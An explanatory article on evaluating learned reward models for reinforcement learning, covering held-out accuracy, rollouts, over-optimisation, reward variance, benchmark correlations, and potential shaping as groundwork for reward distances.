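# Evaluating reward functions without test sets: reward distances and interpretability methods

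## Learned reward functions and the usual ways to check them

A reward function assigns a number to each step or output of an artificial agent. Reinforcement learning methods train the agent to maximize the total of these numbers, so people use the reward function to specify what they want the agent to do. In a video game, a programmer can write the function by hand, for example by giving a point when the ball hits a brick and nothing otherwise. For most other tasks, nobody knows how to write it, so developers train a neural network on human or AI judgements to produce the numbers. Such a network is called a reward model, and it is a standard tool for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant.

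An agent trained on a reward model will pursue whatever the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong, so developers want to check the model before they rely on it. They usually either measure how often it agrees with human choices left out of its training data, or train an agent on it and watch what the agent does.

### States, actions, return and regret

Suppose a robot is in a hallway with three doors, which lead to rooms A, B and C. The *state* is the robot's location. An *action* is what it does next, here going through one of the doors. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities of reaching each next state from a given state and action. Here an unlocked door always leads to its room, but a locked door or a slippery floor would change these probabilities. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, such as "always take door A". In general, it gives a probability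 for each action in each state.

Suppose the owner wants the robot in room A, would settle for B, and gets nothing out of C. The ground-truth reward, meaning the reward function that states what is really wanted, could then be 2 for every step that ends in A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Once inside a room, the robot stays there. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, with later ones counting for less:

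r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its value and a reward ten steps away for about a third. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. A robot that goes straight to A earns 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 20. Going to B earns 10, and going to C earns 0. When chance plays a part, J(π) is the average return of a policy π. An optimal policy maximizes J(π).

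*Regret* is the ground-truth reward lost by optimising a different reward function. Let π₁ be the best policy for the ground-truth reward and π₂ the best policy for the other reward function. The regret is J(π₁) − J(π₂), where J is the return under the ground-truth reward. In the robot example, the regret is 20 − 10 = 10 if π₂ takes the robot to B, and zero if π₂ takes it to A, whatever rewards the other function assigns elsewhere.

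Language models fit a simpler version of the same scheme. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) defines the state as a prompt x, the action as a complete response y, and the policy as the model's distribution over responses. The response does not determine the next prompt, so there are normally no state transitions. Each response gets a single reward, and implementations usually set γ to 1.

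### Training a reward model from pairs

Researchers learn reward functions when the reward is hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function. A simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. The reward can be learned from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, but people cannot demonstrate everything, such as how to move a body with many joints and a very non-human shape. Having a person score every step would take far too long.

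"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) learned a reward model from human comparisons. Contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the rewards the model predicted. Half an hour to five hours of human time per task was enough for most of the games and simulated robots tested, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

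With language models the clips become responses. A person sees two responses to the same prompt x and picks one. Call the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The reward model is typically itself a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number r(x,y). To connect these numbers with the person's choice, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that y⁺ wins to be

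σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Training then adjusts the network to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

In this loss, the difference r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) is the margin by which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and it is negative when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The function σ converts that margin into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. With equal scores, the probability is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13, while a margin of −2 raises it to 2.13. The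 gradient with respect to the margin is about seven times as large for the wrongly ranked pair as for the correctly ranked one. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly therefore have the most influence on training.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that people make fewer and fewer mistakes as the gap between two responses widens. Christiano and colleagues did not think this was true of their contractors, so they built in a 10% chance that an answer was random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also presents the Bradley-Terry model as a simplification that is useful because it yields a simple loss but leaves out much of what makes preferences vary.

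It is still widely used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built this way from a 72-billion-parameter language model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which concerns conversational characters in a live product, uses Bradley-Terry scores from a 70-billion-parameter model to guide reinforcement learning. Other designs include models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning and language models prompted to act as judges.

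### Held-out accuracy

The first of the two checks, held-out accuracy, is easy to run. Developers set aside some of the labelled pairs before training, then measure the share of these pairs that the trained reward model ranks as the labels do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to one preferred response and any number K of rejected ones. Accuracy is then the share of cases in which the model scores the preferred response above all K others. Guessing gives 50% when K = 1 and 25% when K = 3.

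According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the benchmark RewardBench counts how many pairs of responses a reward model ranks correctly in chat, reasoning and safety, and its successor, RewardBench 2, has the model pick the best of four responses to unseen prompts.

The pairs have to be unseen because a network can memorise the ones it trained on. The small reward model in *OR Else* (2026), for example, ranks 60–61% of pairs correctly, but those are training pairs, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 16,038 held-out votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a reward model and then training a policy on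 it.) The most accurate purpose-built reward model agreed with the voters 66.6% of the time, excluding ties.

Two years later, Shang and colleagues still call ranking accuracy the primary metric for reward models. They say it is popular because it requires only preference labels from people, who can't supply the ground-truth reward. But it covers only the responses in the test set, and a policy produces different responses as it trains.

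### The rollout method

The second check, called the *rollout method*, is to train a policy on the learned reward function and examine what the policy does. A rollout is a recorded run of a policy. This is the older of the two checks and dates back to the first work on inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues also held out some of their comparisons, but mainly to keep the reward model from overfitting. They judged success by how well the agent played, or by watching it.

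Frick and colleagues call the language-model version of this the gold standard, but also "prohibitively expensive". In their experiment, nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each model's scores were used to produce a set of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers trained a copy of one small language model on each set and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days, where they collected 12,190 votes. They stopped at nine because of the cost. Training policies takes noticeable time even in toy settings. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used a task in which a point slides along a line. Training a single policy took about 16 minutes, and they put the total time for five reward functions, three times each, at just over four hours. A quick version of the direct comparison they proposed as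 an alternative took 17 seconds.

Expense would be tolerable if the answer were reliable. Gleave and colleagues point out two ways in which it is not.

The first is a false negative, in which a developer rejects a correct reward function because the training run failed. Suppose the robot's learned reward matches the ground truth exactly, but during training the robot happens to try door B early, collects a steady reward of 1 there, and never explores further. The developer sees the robot in the wrong room and discards the reward function. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) makes the same point, that a bad rollout often leaves it unclear whether the reward function or the training failed.

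Bad luck alone does not explain this. Shang and colleagues analysed policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement, which raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average. They proved that if the policy starts out more likely to produce a mediocre output than the best one, the mediocre output can gain probability and stall progress for an arbitrarily long time, even when the reward is the ground truth. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, but the problem is the same one the robot had in room B.

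The Chatbot Arena experiment may contain cases of this sort. The untrained model had a rating of 1178. Training with the best reward model raised it to 1216, but four of the nine reward models did not improve it, leaving it between 1172 and 1176. One of those four, which has 20 billion parameters, produced a rating of 1173, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same series produced 1204. The larger one may really be worse, or it may have suited this training method badly. We can't tell which from the votes, and Frick and colleagues caution that their rankings come from one base model and one training algorithm.

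A false positive is more worrying because nothing looks wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, adapted to the robot's building, the owner ranks room A over B over C, but the reward model has learned A over C over B. It gives 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B. A policy trained on it walks to room A every time and earns the full return of 20. Its regret is zero, and a developer watching its rollouts would find no fault. A test set in which every pair included room A would also miss the error. If door A is then locked, the best policy for the learned reward goes to C, the room the owner likes least, and earns 0, although B is open and would have earned 10.

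The reward function was already flawed during testing, but the test environment never exercised the flawed part. Many reward functions lead to the right behaviour in any one environment, but only a few of them match what the user wants. Some researchers have responded by testing in a second, different environment. This would have exposed the robot's flaw only if someone had thought to lock that particular door. It also requires more training runs, and behaviour in every other environment remains untested.

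### What a direct check would have to deliver

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, find both checks unsatisfactory for much the same reasons, and their objections suggest what a better check would do. It would evaluate the reward function directly, without training a policy, and ideally catch a bad reward function before it is used in training. Skalse and colleagues also want the result tied to regret, so that a good result guarantees low regret even in the worst case and a bad result means that optimising the reward function could go badly. As the robot example shows, the result should also be informative about what happens after door A is locked. The check should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, as when one reward function is double another.

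The obvious way to grade a learned reward function is to compare it with the ground-truth reward. Benchmarks provide that reward, but as Michaud and colleagues observe, people learn reward functions precisely when they cannot write the true one down.

Researchers have proposed two families of methods. Reward distances measure how far apart two reward functions are with a single number. Gleave and colleagues published the first one in 2020. Interpretability methods probe one reward function to find which input features drive its score. Michaud and colleagues brought these methods to learned reward functions the same year.

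## Why accuracy on held-out data is a poor check

Held-out accuracy is an average over one set of response pairs. A reward model that ranks 90% of them correctly has a 10% error rate on similar responses from the people or models that supplied the test set. Each update in policy training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the reward model has to score responses increasingly unlike those in the test set.

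When a policy is trained on a reward model's scores, a response that the reward model overrates gains more probability than an equally good response that it scores correctly. Errors that were rare in the test set can therefore become common in the policy's output, and most of them will be overestimates.

### A rare error that a test set misses

Suppose one in every 10,000 of a language model's responses to a prompt contains an invented quotation, and the reward model wrongly scores these responses above all the others. A developer tests the reward model on 2,000 pairs of responses from the same language model. The chance that none of the 4,000 responses contains an invented quotation is 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%. If one does, it affects a single pair and lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is too small a drop to notice.

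The developer then uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. If any of the n responses is flawed, a flawed response is kept. This happens 0.16% of the time with n = 16, 9.5% with n = 1,000 and 63% with n = 10,000. A policy optimised without limit gives a flawed response every time. The reward model and its accuracy are the same in all of these cases, and only the amount of optimisation differs.

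Real training runs stop well short of the limit, so the danger is smaller than the example suggests. In policy gradient, each response influences the update in proportion to its current probability, so a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has almost no influence at first. Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, the policies trained on them stay close for a given length of training. However, the probability threshold for this result shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. Rare errors therefore matter most when developers train for a long time or sample very heavily.

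### Over-optimisation

Researchers usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved a policy. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely gives. For best-of-n sampling it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. A policy that produced only the flawed responses in the example would have a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2.

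Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the term over-optimisation for what can happen as this number rises: the reward model's score keeps going up while the ground-truth reward goes down. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite their experiments as evidence that a policy's true performance starts to fall once its KL divergence grows too large. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise

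average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The hope is that the policy will stay among responses for which the reward model is still roughly right.

### The size of the gaps between scores

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. If a reward model puts a bad response above a good one, it loses the same credit whether the gap is 0.1 or 50. Training does depend on the gap. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

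π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β).

Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, although it changes no ranking at all.

Suppose one reward model scores the flawed responses from the example 1 point above all the others, and a second scores them 10 points above. Both models give the other responses equal scores, so any test of accuracy would give the two models the same result. If β is 1, the best policy under the first model produces the flawed responses 0.027% of the time, up from 0.01%. Under the second, it produces them 69% of the time.

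Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty can make up for errors like these. They wrote the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the ground-truth reward and X is the error. The answer depends on how often X takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

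If an error exceeds t with probability 1/t², it is heavy-tailed, and one response in a million has an error above 1,000 under the starting policy. If training raises that to one response in a hundred, the average reward goes up by about 10 or more, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. If training instead raises the frequency of errors above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 responses, the average reward still goes up by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. A policy can therefore gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence by producing rarer and larger errors. If the error were light-tailed, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ, each of these changes would produce a KL divergence of about 10, so the KL penalty would discourage both.

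Kwa and colleagues turned this into a theorem about language models. If the error is heavy-tailed and the ground-truth reward is light-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high reward, a KL divergence close to zero, and a ground-truth reward no better than the starting policy's. They named this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But if the error and the ground-truth reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the ground-truth reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the ground-truth reward without limit, even though the reward model is imperfect.

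An accuracy test can't distinguish these situations, because errors on one response in a million hardly affect the share of pairs ranked correctly. Kwa and colleagues instead examined the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also had the larger model score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

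These 2024 results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for those two models. They don't establish that the models were safe to optimise, because the favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of the ground-truth reward, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't. The unfavourable theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them, and putting an upper bound on the reward rules out such policies.

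### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can also rank responses correctly but score them too close together for policy gradient to learn quickly. Suppose it gives the three most likely responses to a prompt scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in the right order. Its accuracy on them is perfect, but policy gradient raises a response's probability according to how far its score is above the average, and none of these scores is far above it.

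Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this with the reward variance, which is half the average of

(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²

over two responses y and y′ drawn independently from the policy. They proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for the ground-truth reward as well as for the reward model's own score, and accuracy does not enter into it.

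A policy can improve arbitrarily slowly when trained on a perfectly accurate reward model, yet improve quickly on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as that model scores a single good response far above everything else. Razin and colleagues proved the result about the inaccurate model for a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every response. They also proved that the best reward model can differ from one starting policy to another, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to the likely responses of one language model but not to those of another. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot capture this.

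To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, and they ranked between 63% and 76% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The researchers made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100%. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the sixth model had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five.

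Training on the perfectly accurate reward model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the ground-truth reward directly. After one pass, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's pairs, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

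Those correlations appear to rest on six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. The negative sign is therefore weak evidence about reward models in general, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which models are included. Averaging reward variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94, stronger than either alone. Speed also has a drawback. When training on a learned reward model continued for long enough, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner than it did when training on the ground-truth reward itself, and it could fall.

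A second experiment with four public reward models shows why variance can't replace accuracy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest increase in the reward being trained on, but this did not lead to a higher ground-truth reward. Training on the most accurate of the four did not always give the highest ground-truth reward either.

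### Testing accuracy against results

Researchers can test how much this matters in practice by measuring the accuracy of several reward models, optimising a policy on each, and checking whether the more accurate ones lead to better policies.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did this with ten reward models, all trained from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They varied the quality by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a different share of the training pairs for each model. Each of the ten then served in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised policies by best-of-n sampling and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, with no KL penalty. For each combination they computed

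(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average ground-truth reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised on the reward model being tested, and π* is a policy optimised on the ground truth with the same settings. A value of 1 means that the imperfect reward model did as well as the real one, 0 means that it achieved nothing, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse. The paper's name for this is the "normalised drop ratio", and it serves there as a measure of regret. The name is confusing, because the ratio goes up when the outcome is better.

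Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones.

Swapped labels are also a fairly mild test. The swaps were random, but people who label real data may share a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, that a policy can exploit. The 90 combinations come from ten models, so they are far from independent.

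Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply in the simplest case, where the learned reward is the ground truth plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. Write σᵣ² for the variance of the ground-truth reward and σ² for the variance of the noise. On average, a fraction

d = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

of any increase in the score is then real. They related d to accuracy numerically, but under their assumptions there is also an exact formula, d = sin²(π(a − ½)), where a is the accuracy and π is the number 3.14. An accuracy of 75% gives d = 0.5, so half of any gain in score is real, and an accuracy of 90% gives d = 0.90. In this simple case, optimising harder always helps, only less than the score suggests.

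Some of their best-of-n results did not fit the expected curve. When the model trained on unswapped labels served as the ground truth, its reward hardly fell as n increased. With a model trained on 15% swapped labels as the ground truth instead, the ground-truth reward fell noticeably for nearly all the reward models tested, including some with similar accuracy to models that had caused no decline. Accuracy therefore did not predict which reward models would be over-optimised.

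The choice of test pairs also mattered, but building the test from the policy's own responses did not consistently make it a better predictor. With responses from the Llama model being optimised, the correlation was 0.65 for PPO, slightly above the 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses, but for best-of-n it was 0.64, well below the original 0.75. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the distribution of responses is the problem, since the responses came from the policy before training, and the trained policy gives different ones.

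The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred responses came from near the top of the ground-truth ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. For best-of-n, it was most informative when a middling response was paired with a poor one. PPO moved the policy further, and Wen and colleagues suggest that its results depend mainly on whether the reward model can still tell responses apart once most of them are good.

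The choice of test prompts also affected the correlation. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Rewording a growing share of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation for PPO, even though the policy's own prompts stayed the same.

### Best-of-n sampling and policy training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap between the two kinds of optimisation. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have seen them. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

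For best-of-n sampling, the benchmark was an excellent guide. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks and let each of 113 reward models choose the best one. The scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the results. (A Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.)

RewardBench 2 reports PPO runs with 17 reward models, all starting from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but above that level the score no longer predicted policy quality. All the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that the same starting model reached when trained directly on the preference data.

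That plateau was found only among reward models that suited the policy. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different model from the policy, and top-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy at all. Even reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked badly for the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped, though less, when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same gap with a different KL penalty strength, and other benchmarks had the same weakness.

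The reported figures probably understate the trouble with long training runs, because the figure for each reward model comes from the best intermediate version of the policy over a range of settings. If a policy improved and then got worse through over-optimisation, the decline would not appear in the results.

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of policy training because best-of-n keeps the top-scoring response and so, like accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. With n = 16, best-of-n also stays close to the starting policy. Policy training depends on the gaps between scores and on how the reward model ranks responses that the starting policy would rarely produce.

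### What accuracy is good for

None of these experiments is a reason to ignore accuracy, which correlated positively with results in the larger comparisons of 2024 and 2025. Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, because it picks the response with the highest ground-truth reward. Perfect accuracy here means correctly ranking all the responses that the policy might produce, which a perfect score on a test set does not guarantee. They add that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to over-optimisation. In their experiments, these models typically reached a given ground-truth reward with a smaller KL divergence. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training a policy well.

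Using more responses per prompt improves the test slightly. Wen and colleagues found that ranking five responses instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. However, labelling five responses costs more. When the researchers kept the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit soon diminished, and they gave no significant advantage for PPO.

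The best case for accuracy comes from reward models that score well on many benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after a mixture of human and automatic checks. They trained eight reward models on these with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. One 8-billion-parameter model outscored every existing open reward model on all seven benchmarks. The models' best-of-n results kept improving as n increased, with one exception on one task. Liu and colleagues also report strong downstream results, from tests that included training policies on the reward models.

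In the same study, Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that improving from about 80 to above 90 on the original RewardBench did not consistently lead to higher scores on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Relying on any single benchmark is risky because developers who compete on a test set start to optimize for its scores.

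### Results from 2026

Newer studies have mostly found weaker correlations than Wen and colleagues did. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on each of 13 reward models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out a judgement before giving a verdict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for individual users' preferences, and *PRMB* (2026) introduces one for long counselling conversations. The numbers of reward models in the table are inferred from the published figures, except in the first row.

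| Study | Accuracy measured on | Compared with | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | the prompts used in training | policy gradient | 13 | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE | reinforcement learning | about 7 | 0.37, 0.38, 0.22 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | three personalised benchmarks | PPO | about 6 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
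| *Personalized RewardBench* | three personalised benchmarks | best-of-n | about 6 | 0.09 to 0.26 |
| *PRMB* | RewardBench 2 | best-of-n | about 9 | 0.63 |

With six or seven reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance, so the individual correlations are weak evidence. A correlation also can't be high if the models barely differ, and on one of Lai and colleagues' benchmarks, all the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate. These objections apply less to Shang and colleagues' comparison, for which they chose 13 reward models with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2. They got similar results with a second dataset, with a different stand-in for the ground truth, and with a language model judging the final policies.

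Shang and colleagues also tried to improve the accuracy measure. When a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, the mistake probably does no harm if the bad response still scores below the policy's current average, because its probability will generally fall anyway. Their "harm-aware" accuracy therefore ignores a wrong ranking when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with them were still below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

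Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of accuracy failing. They took two reward models with almost the same scores on three benchmarks: 74.1 and 74.7 on one, 87.9 and 88.5 on another, and 65.2 and 65.1 on the third. They used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of science, coding and instruction following, but the other collapsed, even though its reward model had scored slightly higher on two of the three benchmarks.

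The written judgements offer a possible explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but the reason it gives is that the reply has a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the reasons given for correct verdicts with reference explanations. On the first benchmark, the reasons did not match in 59% of correct verdicts from the reward model that ruined its policy, and in 40% from the other. If a reward model really does prefer replies because they have bulleted lists, a policy trained on its verdicts can learn to produce bulleted lists.

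Counting a verdict as correct only if its reason was also acceptable raised the correlation with training results to between 0.92 and 0.96. The improvement is large, but it comes from about seven reward models, two of which the researchers had trained to give acceptable reasons. The measure also assumes that the stated reason is related to how the model reached its verdict.

A better score on the same test data may not show that a correction to a reward model worked. Lamparth and colleagues studied attempts to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward model. They proved that no score computed only on a fixed test distribution can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or makes the policy worse. This holds even if the test includes the ground-truth reward of every response. Their proof keeps the reward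 model, the correction and the test data the same and changes only the starting policy. The test results are identical, but training succeeds with one starting policy and fails with another.

They also produced such a failure in practice, with one of the 8-billion-parameter reward models from Liu and colleagues. Adding a length penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy also became more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training on the same reward model without the penalty had left this accuracy unchanged.

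The theorem concerns corrections to biased reward models, so it does not prove that accuracy is uninformative in general. Within that setting, it covers far more than accuracy, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that it applies equally to distances between reward functions computed only on the test distribution. They propose examining responses from policies optimised before and after the correction, and tracking features other than the one being corrected. This requires some of the computation that the rollout method needs, although they suggest that best-of-n sampling or a short training run would be enough.

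## When two different reward functions ask for the same behaviour

The simplest way to compare a learned reward function with the ground-truth reward is to subtract one from the other. A reward function assigns a number R(s,a,s′) to each transition from state s to state s′ by action a. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two functions' numbers over all transitions.

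The L2 distance is a poor guide to behaviour. In the robot's building, the owner's rewards for rooms A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying them by 100 makes every return 100 times as large, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the robot still goes to A. Yet the distance between the two reward functions is about 221, counting one transition into each room. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are only about 0.04 away from rewards of −0.02, −0.01 and 0, but the best policy goes to A under the first and to C under the second. Skalse and colleagues point out that such a pair can be made from any reward function R that doesn't give all policies the same return, because εR and −εR order policies oppositely and a small enough ε makes the distance between them as small as one likes.

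A better distance would be zero whenever two reward functions rank all policies in the same order by average return J(π). Gleave and colleagues therefore want a pseudometric, a distance that may be zero between two things that are not identical. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the whole order matters because training often stops short of the best policy. Building such a distance requires knowing which changes to a reward function preserve the order.

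### Potential shaping

Developers sometimes add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. This can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal and rode in circles instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and potential shaping adds

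γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from s to s′. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. After n steps, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's average return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ordering of policies stays the same.

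A new environment has two states, A and B, and a goal G. The agent starts at A and steps to B, where it can stay or go to G. Once in G, it remains there. The reward is 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Φ is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

| Transition | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B → B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
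| B → G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| G → G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the new reward function, going to G is still better than staying at B by the same margin, even though the function gives a large reward for reaching B and a penalty for reaching the goal. The return for going from A to G was 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it is now 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 0.9. Staying at B for ever used to return 0. It now returns 4.5 for the first step, followed by small penalties whose discounted total is −4.5, so it still returns 0.

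The L2 distance between the two reward functions in the table is about 6.7. The distance between the original and its negative, which makes reaching the goal the worst outcome, is only 2.

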